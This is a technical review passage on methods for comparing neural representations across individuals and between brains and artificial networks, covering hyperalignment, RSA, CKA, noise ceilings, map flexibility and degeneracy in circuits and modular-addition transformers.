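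Multiplying by $R_s^{\top}$ reverses the rotation, taking a pattern from the common space back to the voxels of person $s$. Haxby and colleagues used this to predict where each person's face and scene regions would be, using only other people's responses to faces, houses and objects. The predictions closely matched the regions found in each person's own scans. In a later study by Jiahui and colleagues (2019), predicted and measured maps of face selectivity correlated above 0.80 in several areas toward the back of the brain. A film can thus replace a set of localizer scans for one person, provided that other people have done those scans. *Cross-movie prediction of individualized functional topography* extends the idea to people who have watched different films.

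Projecting data this way does not blur them much. Guntupalli and colleagues compared responses at a point in one brain with responses at the same point and its neighbors in other brains. After anatomical alignment, the neighbors matched almost as well as the point itself. After hyperalignment, the match dropped sharply at the next point, about 3 millimeters away.

A reported location is always a place in a particular brain. To report a result for a patch of cortex, researchers usually express everyone's data in the anatomy of one reference person, so the patch contains data from slightly different places in everybody else. Choosing another reference person gives a similar overall alignment but a somewhat different map of where people's data agree.

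### What becomes of individual differences

Hyperalignment separates two kinds of difference that anatomical alignment mixes together. After alignment, each person's data are

$$B_s R_s = M + D_s$$

The rotation $R_s$ describes how the shared information is laid out across that person's voxels, and the residual $D_s$ is what still differs after the layouts are aligned. Two people who have the same patterns in different places will have small residuals. But if one of them distinguishes two kinds of animal that the other treats alike, no rotation can remove that difference, so it stays in the residual.

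Some of the differences that remain after hyperalignment are noise, so researchers have to check whether they are stable. Feilong and colleagues (2018), whose results the 2020 review describes, measured how similar each pair of people was in two independent sets of data. Hyperalignment made people more alike, as expected, but in 82% of searchlights the remaining differences were more consistent between the two datasets than the differences after anatomical alignment. Most of this improvement in consistency came from fine-scale patterns. According to the review, these fine-scale differences also predicted general intelligence better than coarse ones did.

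Studies that identify people by their connectivity, such as Finn and colleagues', can use hyperalignment to remove much of the difference in where regions lie. Hyperalignment does not separate layout from content perfectly, because it removes any difference that a rotation can remove, whatever caused it. Researchers interested in layout would need to study the rotations themselves, because the aligned data no longer contain most of the information about layout.

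### Aligning people who saw different things

The standard method requires all participants to see the same stimuli, so a laboratory cannot simply add its participants to another laboratory's common space. Connectivity alignment is one solution. Since 2025, researchers have found several others that still use responses to stimuli.

One way to align two people's brain activity without showing them the same pictures is to use an artificial network as an intermediary. Wang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-individual and inter-site neural code conversion without shared stimuli*, started with a decoder that predicts, from one person's brain activity, how an image-recognition network responds to the picture that person is seeing. They then trained a converter to turn a second person's activity into input for this decoder, so that the decoder's output matched the network's response to the picture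 the second person had seen. Accuracy was about the same when the two people's training pictures came from different categories, and the method also worked between laboratories with different scanners.

Wang and colleagues' method needs a separate converter for every pair of people. Papathanasiou and colleagues instead trained a single common space, using one shared decoder that had to reconstruct an image network's response to each photograph from that space. On 128 new photographs, their method found the right match in another person's data 46.2% of the time, compared with 21.8% for the shared response model and 18.4% for Procrustes. The comparison favors the new method because it could learn from the thousands of photographs that each person saw alone, while the older methods could use only the 872 shared ones. However, access to this extra data is also the practical reason to use a method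 that doesn't need shared stimuli.

The drawback, as Papathanasiou and colleagues point out, is that their common space can capture only structure that the network also represents. The method will miss anything that people share but the network lacks.

Marcos-Manchón and colleagues aligned different people's brain activity without an intermediary. They trained a separate encoder on each person's data, which compressed the activity into a short list of numbers that stayed similar when the person saw the same photograph again. They grouped each person's compressed patterns into clusters and measured how similar the clusters were to one another. An algorithm then paired the clusters of two people so that these similarities matched as closely as possible. The team used the pairs to compute a rough rotation between the two people's patterns with Procrustes analysis, then refined it by repeatedly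 matching each pattern to its nearest neighbor in the other brain and recomputing the rotation.

The method relies on the patterns forming an irregular shape. In the toy example, the face and the shoe are equally far from the house, so distances alone cannot distinguish the two. Thousands of photographs form a less symmetrical shape, but the algorithm can still find a wrong match. The team therefore ran it ten times for each pair of people and selected the rotations that were most consistent with one another. Rotations are consistent when going from person A to B and then to C gives the same result as going straight from A to C.

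The right photograph came first among 515 in 78% of cases, and in 82% after the team combined all the rotations into one common space. Chance was 0.2%. Rotations learned from shared photographs did only slightly better, at 88%. The correspondence behind the first two results came from the brain data alone, which is strong evidence that people's visual responses have a similar geometry. Part of the similarity might still come from the encoders, because all eight had the same design and training objective. The team says it has not yet separated the encoders' contribution from the brains'.

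In *Latent Prediction Yields Cross-Subject Alignable Representations in Sensory-Evoked fMRI*, Jassim, Bosch and colleagues (2026) used the same matching procedure with more detailed encoders for four people from the same dataset. They trained a decoder on one person's visual regions to identify which of 300 photographs the person was seeing. It was right 97.2% of the time for that person. For the others, it was right 62.4% of the time after alignment and 0.6% without alignment, which is close to chance.

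Both studies used people who had spent 30 to 40 sessions in the scanner and had seen most photographs three times. The encoders need these repetitions to tell signal from noise, and most fMRI studies have far fewer. The method doesn't require people to see the same pictures, but the photographs all came from a single collection, so everyone saw the same kinds of picture. Neither team has tested whether the method works when one person sees landscapes and another sees faces.

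## How does representational similarity analysis compare systems without matching their parts?

Researchers can use representational similarity analysis (RSA) to test whether two brains organize the same pictures in the same way. They don't need to align the brains first, because RSA compares the distances between response patterns, and a rotation leaves those distances unchanged. The researcher shows both systems the same stimuli, measures how far apart each pair of responses is within each system, and correlates the two sets of distances. The parts of one system don't have to correspond to the parts of the other, so RSA can compare a person with a monkey, or a brain with a language model.

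In *Matching Categorical Object Representations in Inferior Temporal Cortex of Man and Monkey*, Kriegeskorte, Mur and colleagues (2008) showed that neurons cannot match one-to-one across individuals because different individuals have different numbers of them. They compared the fine pattern inside a region to a fingerprint, which is unique, and the region itself to a finger, which everyone has. RSA removes the need to match the fine patterns, but researchers still have to decide which regions or network layers to compare with each other.

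### Four pictures, two systems

Suppose a patch of cortex with three voxels and a network layer with two units respond to four pictures as follows:

| | Voxel 1 | Voxel 2 | Voxel 3 | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Dog | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Cup | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Chair | 0 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 2 |

The squared Euclidean distance between two pictures is the sum of the squared differences between their responses. In the cortex, the cat and the dog differ by 1, 0 and −1, so their distance is 2. Doing this for all six pairs gives each system a distance table, known formally as a representational dissimilarity matrix:

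| Pair | Distance in cortex (rank) | Distance in network (rank) |
|---|---|---|
| Cat–dog | 2 (1) | 2 (1) |
| Cat–cup | 18 (5) | 13 (4) |
| Cat–chair | 29 (6) | 34 (6) |
| Dog–cup | 10 (3) | 5 (2) |
| Dog–chair | 17 (4) | 20 (5) |
| Cup–chair | 5 (2) | 9 (3) |

The ranks differ by 1 for four of the six pairs, which gives a Spearman rank correlation of

$$1 - \frac{6 \times (1+1+1+1)}{6 \times (6^2-1)} \approx 0.89$$

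In both systems, the cat and dog are most alike and the cat and chair least alike. But the cup is closer to the chair in the cortex and closer to the dog in the network.

Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend comparing the ranks of distances because a brain signal may not grow in proportion to the neural activity behind it. If a candidate model predicts many equal distances, such as the same distance between any two animals, they recommend Kendall's $\tau_A$ instead of Spearman's rank correlation. In their simulation, Spearman's correlation gave two crude category models higher scores than the true model.

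The $n(n-1)/2$ distances in a table for $n$ stimuli are not independent, because a noisy response to the cat affects every distance that involves the cat. Researchers therefore test a match by shuffling the stimulus labels in one table and checking how often a shuffled table matches as well as the real one. The four stimuli in the toy example have only 24 possible orders, so even a perfect match would be weak evidence.

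### Choosing a distance

Euclidean distance depends on how strongly a region responds as well as on the shape of the response pattern. Correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two patterns, ignores overall strength. The patterns (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a correlation distance of zero, although the second response is twice as strong.

Correlation distance can mislead when a region barely responds. *Categorical representation from sound and sight in the ventral occipito-temporal cortex* explains that two stimuli that evoke no response produce only noise, and two noise patterns have a correlation near 0. Their distance is then near 1, so the stimuli look very different even though the region responds to neither. The study instead used the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell each pair of stimuli apart. However, accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so it does not reflect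 differences between pairs that are all easy to distinguish. Another option, Mahalanobis distance, gives less weight to directions where the measurements are noisy.

### Removing the noise from a distance

Noise makes distances too large on average. If a region responds identically to two pictures, the true distance is zero, but the measured patterns will still differ. Diedrichsen, Berlot and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing representational geometries using whitened unbiased-distance-matrix similarity*, analyzed this bias and its standard remedy, which is to compute each distance from separate scans.

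Let $\delta$ be the true difference between two patterns, and let $\hat\delta_1 = \delta + e_1$ and $\hat\delta_2 = \delta + e_2$ be the differences measured in two scanning runs with independent errors. Multiplying a measured difference by itself gives, on average,

$$E[\hat\delta_1 \cdot \hat\delta_1] = \delta\cdot\delta + E[e_1 \cdot e_1]$$

The last term is always positive because the noise multiplies itself. Multiplying the difference from one run by the difference from the other gives

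$$E[\hat\delta_1 \cdot \hat\delta_2] = \delta\cdot\delta$$

This cross-validated distance is correct on average. Individual estimates can be negative, and when the true distance is zero, positive and negative errors cancel out over many pairs.

Noise can bias a correlation between tables when it changes some distances more than others. A stimulus with fewer usable trials is noisier, so all its distances come out too large. Stimuli shown close together in time can share noise, which makes them look too similar. Diedrichsen and colleagues simulated pure noise for four stimuli, with a correlation of 0.15 between neighbors in the sequence, and tested which of two models fitted better. Neither should have had an advantage, but one model won in about 77% of simulations with ordinary distances, compared with 50% with cross-validated distances.

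Cross-validation makes each estimate more variable, especially with only two runs. In a similar test, ordinary distances led to the right model slightly more often than cross-validated ones when the noise was independent and equal for all stimuli. Researchers can usually skip cross-validation with trained networks, whose responses contain no noise.

### How well could any model do?

Researchers often test a model of the brain by correlating its distance table with the tables of several people. Even a perfect model of what people have in common would score below 1, because people differ and their data are noisy. The noise ceiling is an estimate of the score such a model would get.

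Nobody knows the true shared table, so Nili and colleagues calculate two bounds. For the upper bound, they correlate each person's table with the average of everyone's tables. The result is too high because the average includes that person's own noise. For the lower bound, they correlate each person's table with the average of everyone else's. The result is usually too low because an average over a limited number of people is an imperfect estimate of the shared table.

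Suppose each of $N$ people has the shared table plus independent deviations of the same size, and any two people's tables correlate at $\rho$. The true shared table would then correlate with each person's at $\sqrt{\rho}$, and the bounds would be

$$\text{lower} = \frac{\rho\sqrt{N-1}}{\sqrt{1+(N-2)\rho}}, \qquad \text{upper} = \sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)\rho}{N}}$$

With ten people and $\rho = 0.3$, the ceiling's lower bound is 0.49, its true value is 0.55 and its upper bound is 0.61. With 100 people, the bounds narrow to 0.54 and 0.55. A model that scores 0.5 is therefore doing well, though the same score would be poor if the ceiling were 0.9.

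The ceiling counts stable differences between people as noise. According to *Statistical inference on representational geometries*, it lies below 1 because of both variation between people and errors in the tables. A model can therefore reach the ceiling without capturing anything that makes one person's table different from another's.

### The same pictures in monkeys and people

Kriegeskorte and colleagues compared the inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognizing objects, in monkeys and humans. They used 92 pictures of faces, bodies, animals, plants and manufactured things. The monkey data came from 674 neurons in two animals, recorded one at a time with electrodes. The human data came from fMRI scans of four people, using the 316 voxels in each person that responded most strongly to pictures in separate runs. They averaged the four people's tables without needing to align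 their voxels.

The distances in the two species correlated at 0.49 across the 4,186 pairs of pictures. In both species, living and nonliving things formed separate clusters, with faces and bodies as smaller clusters among the living things. The clustering algorithm did not use these category labels. Noise in either table tends to lower the correlation, so the true agreement may be higher.

Two tables could match merely because both separate living from nonliving things, so the team also compared them within each category. The correlation was 0.51 among living things and 0.20 among nonliving things, so the tables also matched on some finer distinctions. The team detected no agreement about which human faces look alike (−0.05) or which animal faces do (0.12), but these comparisons used only 12 pictures each and could easily have missed a modest match. Human faces were further apart in the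 human table than in the monkey one, which hints that each species is better at telling its own kind apart, but the reverse pattern for monkey and ape faces was not statistically significant.

### Does a person's own table predict that person's judgments?

Differences between people's distance tables might affect how they see the world, or they might be noise. Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, tested this by scanning people on two days while they looked at unfamiliar pictures and at pictures of things that mattered to them personally. The study had 20 participants, and the personal pictures came from their own photo albums (Charest, 2018, *Tracking object representations in the brain*).

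The analysis compares each person's table with their own table from the other day and with everyone else's. Let $D_s^{1}$ and $D_s^{2}$ be the tables of person $s$ on the two days, and let $r$ be the correlation between two tables. The individuation index is

$$I = \text{mean of } r(D_s^{1}, D_s^{2}) - \text{mean of } r(D_s^{1}, D_t^{2}) \text{ for } s \neq t$$

An index above zero means people resemble themselves more than they resemble one another. Charest and colleagues found this in both early visual cortex and inferior temporal cortex.

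The participants also arranged the pictures on a screen, putting similar ones close together. This gave each person a second table, based on the similarities they perceived. Distances in the inferior temporal cortex predicted these judgments in general. A person's own brain table predicted their judgments better than other people's brain tables did for personally meaningful pictures, but not for unfamiliar ones.

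Other people's tables may have been worse predictors simply because they described different photographs, since each person's meaningful pictures came from their own album. Ferko, Blumenthal and colleagues (2022), in *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities*, avoided this problem by showing 23 people the same 40 pictures, four from each of ten everyday categories. People mostly agreed about which examples looked alike. On average, a person's judgments correlated at 0.69 with the mean of everyone else's.

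In two regions deeper in the temporal lobe, the perirhinal cortex and part of the entorhinal cortex, a person's own brain table predicted their judgments better than it predicted other people's. Tables from the early visual cortex and a nearby object-selective region showed no such advantage and instead matched the group's average judgments, although both regions had response patterns that were stable and specific to each person. Reliable differences between brains are therefore not always related to differences in what people report seeing.

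### People, vision models and language models

RSA makes it easy to compare many systems at once. For example, *Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images* used 573 vision models and 64 language models with the same 100 pictures.

Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, compared the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset with one another and with 37 models. For each person, they made a distance table for every area in Glasser and colleagues' atlas, then correlated the tables for the same area across people. Agreement was strongest in the early visual cortex. It was also strong in an area that responds to scenes, on the underside of the brain, and in one that responds to animals, people and movement, on the side.

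The vision models received the photographs and the language models received written captions. Each model's score for a brain area came from its best-matching layer. Vision models matched the brain best in the areas where people also matched one another best, and the two measures were closely related across areas ($R^2 = 0.94$). Some of this probably reflects data quality, because areas with noisy data score low in both comparisons.

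Language models matched mainly the area on the side of the brain, and they did better there than vision models. Their scores were near zero or negative in the early visual cortex and the scene area. These models were trained to predict the next word. Earlier studies found a match near the scene area with language models trained to recognize sentences of similar meaning, so the result may not hold for all language models. The comparison is also limited because the captions left out most of the visual detail. The match was already present in the first layer, and a model's first-layer score almost perfectly predicted its highest score. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla take this as a sign that the match depends more on which things a caption mentions than on how the model combines its words.

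### Centered kernel alignment

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA), a close relative of RSA, for comparing trained networks. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) calls it one of the most widely used measures for this purpose.

CKA starts from similarities instead of distances. Let $X$ hold one network's responses, with a row for each stimulus and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ hold the other's. First subtract each unit's average response from its column. Then compute

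$$K = XX^{\top}, \qquad L = YY^{\top}$$

Each entry of $K$ is the dot product of the first network's responses to two stimuli, which is large when the responses are strong and point in the same direction. Both tables have one row and one column per stimulus, so the networks can have different numbers of units. The most common version, linear CKA, is

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(KL)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(KK)\,\mathrm{tr}(LL)}}$$

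The numerator multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds up the products. The denominator scales the result so that identical tables score 1. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables when we treat each as one long list of numbers.

Rotating a network's responses doesn't change the score. If $R$ is a rotation, then $(XR)(XR)^{\top} = XRR^{\top}X^{\top} = XX^{\top}$. Shuffling the units is a special case, so their arbitrary order doesn't affect CKA either. Doubling every response multiplies $K$ by four, but the denominator cancels this factor. Stretching some directions more than others does change the score.

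The link with RSA is that the similarities determine the distances. The squared distance between stimuli $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij} = K_{ii} + K_{jj} - 2K_{ij}$$

Diedrichsen and colleagues proved that linear CKA is a form of RSA. It is the cosine similarity between two tables of squared distances, after correcting for related errors in distances that share a stimulus. The proof assumes that the noise is independent and equal across stimuli. In simulations based on three fMRI experiments, RSA picked the right model more often with this correction.

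CKA scores and RSA correlations are on different scales. In the toy example, the cortex and network have a CKA of 0.96, but a system that puts all four pictures equally far apart, and so has no information about which are alike, would still score 0.64 against the cortex. Diedrichsen and colleagues recommend such a system as a baseline for a closely related score, which is often close to 1 for most models. Small stimulus sets can also inflate CKA, as *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) points out. An unbiased version corrects for this and can fall slightly below zero.

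### When the stimuli confound two properties

Dujmović and colleagues object that two systems can have similar distance tables because the stimuli confound two properties. Suppose the cat and dog are photographed on grass, and the cup and chair on a wooden floor. One system separates living from nonliving things, and the other separates green backgrounds from brown ones. Their tables are identical, so RSA gives a perfect correlation.

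The researcher can expose the difference by moving the dog indoors and the cup onto the grass. The first system still groups the cat with the dog, but the second now groups the cat with the cup. The correlation between their tables falls from 1 to −0.5, and CKA falls from 1 to 0. This test only works for properties the researcher has thought of. Large collections of natural photographs do not solve the problem by themselves, because animals appear on grass more often than cups.

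Kriegeskorte and colleagues had some evidence against this objection. The face cluster included animal faces that looked very different from human ones, and neither simple models of visual features nor the early visual cortex showed the same clusters. Still, the distance table for the early visual cortex correlated at 0.38 with the one for the inferior temporal cortex in the same people, not far below the 0.49 between species. Two regions can evidently organize pictures quite differently and still have substantially correlated distance tables.

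The choice of stimuli can also hide a real pattern. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla repeated their analysis with two other sets of pictures. The same brain areas agreed across people, but the full division into two routes appeared only with pictures rich in scenes and social content.

### Large dimensions and single scores

A few large dimensions can dominate the score. Take two systems that both separate living from nonliving things strongly, with responses of 3 and −3. Each also has a second, weaker dimension with responses of 1 and −1. In system A it separates small things from large ones, and in system B black things from brown ones:

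| | Both systems: living or not | System A: size | System B: color |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black cat | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Brown dog | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Brown cup | −3 | 1 | −1 |
| Black chair | −3 | −1 | 1 |

The second dimensions are uncorrelated, but the distance tables correlate at 0.98 and CKA is 0.99. The living–nonliving dimension has nine times the variance of the second, and CKA in effect squares this ratio, so the disagreement barely lowers CKA.

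Small dimensions can matter. Han and Bonner (2025) analyzed brain activity during films and found that differences between people persist across dimensions of very different sizes. Different ranges of dimensions captured different aspects of how individuals processed the films. To give small dimensions more weight, a researcher could use canonical correlation analysis, which rescales all dimensions to the same variance before comparing them. In the example, this gives one perfect correlation and one of zero, for an average of 0.5. But it also weights dimensions that are mostly noise as heavily as the rest.

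A single score also doesn't show which stimuli the systems differ on. Each stimulus has its own row of distances, so researchers can compare the systems one stimulus at a time. Kriegeskorte and colleagues correlated each picture's distances to the other 91 pictures across species and found significant agreement for about two-thirds of the pictures. Agreement was lowest for an eggplant and the back of a human head, the only two pictures that participants described as ambiguous.

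### A score without a map

Even when two systems match well, RSA does not show which part of one corresponds to which part of the other. The 0.89 in the first example can't be used to predict the network's response to a new picture from the cortex's response, or to find the network's counterpart of voxel 2. Nili and colleagues accept this loss of the detailed layout in exchange for a summary of the whole population of voxels or units.

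RSA and CKA do not map one network onto another, which seriously limits their use for interpretability. A high CKA between two networks suggests that they organize their inputs similarly, but it does not help a researcher who has found a concept's direction in one network locate it in the other. That requires an explicit map, such as a Procrustes rotation. Before building one, the researcher can use RSA or CKA to see which pairs of layers are similar enough to be worth aligning.

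## When does a match fail to show a shared mechanism?

A map between two brains or networks can predict new responses well even if the two systems work differently. If the map is flexible, its own computation can account for much of the accuracy, so it can relate systems that have little in common. Two systems can also produce identical behavior by different means, which is called degeneracy.

### How much a map can change

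The usual maps form a series in which each kind includes all the kinds above it:

| Kind of map | What it treats as irrelevant |
|---|---|
| Reordering of units | The number each unit happens to have |
| Rotation | Also which units carry which information |
| Any invertible linear map | Also how large each dimension of the response is |
| Nonlinear map | Also the form in which the system holds the information |

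When a comparison only allows units to be reordered, a good match means that individual units respond alike. Procrustes alignment, RSA and CKA all ignore rotations, so a good match under any of them doesn't show that individual units correspond. Linear regression, the most common way to predict brain responses from a network, can also amplify a weak dimension until it dominates.

A nonlinear map can transform its input much more than a linear map can. The pixels of a photograph contain all the information needed to recognize a face, so a powerful enough nonlinear map could predict the responses of someone's face area from the pixels alone. The match would be excellent, but it wouldn't show a shared mechanism, because the computation needed to recognize the face would happen in the map.

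### Letting the population set the standard

The strictest map available may be too strict. If researchers cannot match two healthy mice neuron by neuron, a model that fails the same test may still be a good model of a mouse. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (Thobani, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes using the strictest class of maps that still predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. A model should then match an animal under the same class of maps.

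The team first tried this on artificial networks. They trained copies of an image network from different seeds, showed them 10,000 images, fitted maps on 80% of the images and tested them on the rest. In the middle layers, linear maps between the same layer of two copies were only moderately accurate because of the activation function, which each unit applies to its summed input. These networks used softplus, a smooth version of the rule that sets negative numbers to zero. Before softplus, the copies' responses were close to linearly related at every layer. Softplus disrupted this relation, and the next layer's sums restored it.

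Thobani and colleagues therefore built a map that undoes softplus, applies a linear map and then applies softplus again. With $\sigma$ for softplus, $x$ for one copy's responses, and $T$ and $b$ for the fitted weights and offsets, the prediction for the other copy is

$$\hat{y} = \sigma\left(\sigma^{-1}(x)\,T + b\right)$$

This map predicted responses much better than linear regression did. A seven-layer network trained as a map on a million response patterns did not do substantially better than this map, so the extra flexibility was unnecessary.

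A good map should also fail when it relates parts that differ. For a given layer in one copy, let $a$ be its average dissimilarity to the same layer in other copies and $b$ its average dissimilarity to different layers. The team measured specificity as

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

Suppose a suitable map gives $a = 0.2$ and $b = 0.8$, for a specificity of 0.75. A map that is too strict makes everything look dissimilar. It might give $a = 0.7$ and $b = 0.8$, which lowers specificity to about 0.13. A map that is too flexible makes everything look similar. It might give $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.2$, for a specificity of 0.5. The real results followed this pattern, with the softplus map more specific than both unit matching and the seven-layer network.

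The team then used electrode recordings from six brain areas in 31 mice that saw 118 visual stimuli. Unit matching was the worst at predicting a mouse's responses, linear regression was better, and an approximate version of the softplus map was best. For the human data in the Natural Scenes Dataset, linear regression with a penalty on large weights was best. Accounting for the activation function didn't improve predictions there, perhaps because each voxel pools so many neurons.

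Unit matching was at a disadvantage in the mice because electrodes sample few neurons and may have missed a neuron's counterpart in another animal, but this can't explain its poor results in the artificial networks. A more serious limitation is that the team compared only a handful of map types, so a stricter type might do just as well. Their specificity test also checks only whether a map separates brain areas or layers, so it could miss two systems using different algorithms in the same area.

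The direction of the regression also matters. A regression from a model to a brain can ignore features that only the model has, but a regression from the brain to the model has to predict them. When Thobani and colleagues compared several image networks with human visual cortex, regression from model to brain barely distinguished the networks. Regression from brain to model separated them clearly and gave higher scores to networks trained to place units with similar responses near each other.

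### Are single units shared?

Comparisons that allow rotations ignore the identity of single units, which would be harmless if the units were arbitrary axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) tests whether they are. For two networks of equal size, its score is the average correlation between units under the best one-to-one pairing. For networks of different sizes, a unit can split its match among several partners. Pairing every unit with its most similar partner instead would be misleading, because a very large network contains a good partner for almost any unit.

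Researchers took two image networks and gradually rotated the responses of one. The match score between the networks fell steadily as the rotation increased. This happened in both early and late layers, and for networks with different seeds, architectures and training images. If units were arbitrary, the rotation would have made no difference to the score. Single units in separately trained networks therefore agree more than chance would predict, although far from perfectly.

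One explanation is the activation function. Reordering the units before or after setting negative responses to zero gives the same result, but rotating the responses before or after may not. For example, the responses (1, −1) become (1, 0), and rotating these by 90 degrees gives (0, 1). Rotating first gives (1, 1), which has no negative numbers to set to zero. Rotating a network's responses before the activation function can therefore change what the next layer receives.

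*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks* (Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports that these preferred directions are also consistent between individual brains, and between brains and networks trained on the same kind of input. To find out whether the directions help performance, Srivastava, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the origins of privileged axes in artificial neural networks*, trained 180 image classifiers to agree or disagree with the units of a reference network. Those trained to agree were more accurate at every layer tested. However, copying a trained network may improve accuracy whether or not its particular units matter, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of the directions themselves.

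*Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves that under some conditions, the choice between linear maps and unit matching makes little difference. Suppose two networks are exactly linearly related at two adjacent layers. A unit that switches on at zero puts a kink in the next layer's responses, and a linear map cannot remove or move a kink, so the other network must have a matching unit. If a task requires at least $m$ such units and the layer has $d$, at least a fraction $m/d$ of the units must match. This guarantee is strong for small networks on hard tasks, but it weakens as the number of spare units grows. The paper also extends the result to approximate linear matches.

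Unit matching can also miss real similarities. *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment* (2025) points out that networks may pack the same features into their units in different arrangements. A poor match between units is therefore weak evidence that two networks have different features.

### Twenty million versions of one circuit

Even the right kind of map cannot rule out degeneracy. The classic demonstration comes from the stomatogastric ganglion, a small cluster of neurons in crabs and lobsters. One of its circuits produces the pyloric rhythm, in which three groups of neurons fire bursts in a fixed order. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated a simplified version of this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses.

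They used five versions of two of the neurons and six of the third. Four synapses could have five different strengths, and the other three could have six. Running every combination gave

$$5^6 \times 6^4 = 20{,}250{,}000$$

circuits. About 4 million of them, or 20%, fired in the right order. The team then applied a stricter test based on recordings from 99 lobsters. A circuit passed only if all 15 measurements of its rhythm, such as the length of each burst, were within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2%.

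The successful circuits had little else in common. They included all 150 combinations of model neurons. Six of the seven synapses ranged from absent to 100 nanosiemens, which is strong enough to almost fix the receiving neuron's voltage. The seventh, between the two neurons that follow the pacemaker, was stronger than 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of successful circuits. It is also weak in real animals. Even when Prinz and colleagues selected circuits whose rhythms differed by less than 10% on every measurement, most synapses covered the full range.

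These simulations show what could work, not what animals have. Nowotny and Rabinovich's *Models Wagging the Dog* critically examines the conclusion that real circuits are built this way, including whether databases of models can settle the question. Measurements show that living neurons also vary substantially, but over a much narrower range than the simulated ones. *Failure of Averaging in the Construction of a Conductance-Based Neuron Model* (Golowasch, Goldman and colleagues, 2002) reports that three potassium conductances, which measure how easily potassium ions can cross the cell membrane, varied three- to fourfold in the same identified neuron across 22 crabs.

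It's also debatable whether the simulated circuits have different mechanisms. In all of them, the pacemaker inhibits the other neurons, which then fire as they recover. That description of the mechanism fits every circuit, but one that included the synaptic strengths measured in a single circuit would be wrong about most of the others.

Some general claims about such circuits can still hold. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* tested 100 models with similar rhythms but different parameters. Changes to synapses disrupted the rhythm less than changes to the neurons' own conductances.

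### The average of working neurons

Averaging the parameters of many working examples can fail to reveal their common mechanism, as Golowasch and colleagues showed. They built 2,000 model neurons with random values for five conductances and selected the 164 that fired exactly one spike in each burst. A neuron built with the average conductances of these 164 fired three spikes per burst.

Two conductances, sodium and potassium, explain most of this failure. To fire a second spike, a neuron needs a large potassium conductance to reset it after the first spike and a large sodium conductance to start the next one, so it fires only one spike if either conductance is small. On a plot of sodium against potassium, the one-spike neurons form an L, with one arm along each axis, and their average falls in the empty space between the arms.

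For example, one one-spike neuron had a sodium conductance of 400 and a potassium conductance of 20, while another had 50 and 100. Their averages are 225 and 60, and neither is low. A neuron in the study with almost the same two values fired several spikes per burst, although its other conductances were different.

Researchers would have to measure both conductances in the same cell to expose the problem, because neither one alone separated the neurons into two groups. Averaging doesn't always fail. For each group of neurons that fired more than one spike per burst, the average neuron fired the same number of spikes as the neurons in its group.

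### Two ways to add around a clock

Artificial networks can be degenerate too, even on simple arithmetic. In modular addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. Nanda and colleagues found that a small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) solved this task by placing numbers around a circle and adding their angles. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this the Clock algorithm and found that similar networks do not always learn it.

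Zhong and colleagues used 59 numbers instead of 12. Let $w$ be the angle between consecutive numbers on the circle. To add $a$ and $b$, a Clock network multiplies their coordinates, using identities such as

$$\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb) = \cos(w(a+b))$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is highest for the correct sum.

Other networks used a method that the team named Pizza, which takes the midpoint between the two numbers inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the center, so the network only has to work out which line, or which pair of opposite pizza slices, the midpoint is in. The score for an answer is

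$$\left|\cos\left(\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor is a weakness. On a 12-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite, so their midpoint is the center. The midpoint of 2 and 8 is also the center, so it doesn't distinguish the two sums. Pizza networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. One such network got 91.4% of sums right with three circles, but 32.8% when the team left it with only one.

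A network whose attention was fixed, so that it couldn't easily multiply, learned the Pizza algorithm, while a standard transformer learned the Clock algorithm. Between these extremes, small changes in the network's width or attention strength could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of Pizza at once, and others used neither algorithm.

RSA could easily give the wrong result in this case. If a Clock network and a Pizza network each use one circle with the same spacing, the distances between their numbers are identical, so RSA on this first stage gives a perfect match. But two Clock networks with different spacings have almost uncorrelated squared distances (a correlation of about −0.04 with 59 numbers), even though they use the same algorithm.

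Zhong and colleagues checked what one step of Pizza produces but did not explain how the network computes it. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) later described the step as a form of numerical integration. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are versions of a single, more abstract procedure. In this procedure, each group of units favors a set of evenly spaced answers, such as every fourth number, and different groups use different spacings. The correct answer is the one that all the groups favor. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders after several divisions.

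Clock and Pizza combine evidence from their circles in a similar way, but they do different arithmetic within each circle. Anyone claiming that two networks share a mechanism therefore has to say at what level of detail they share it.

### The same outputs from different representations

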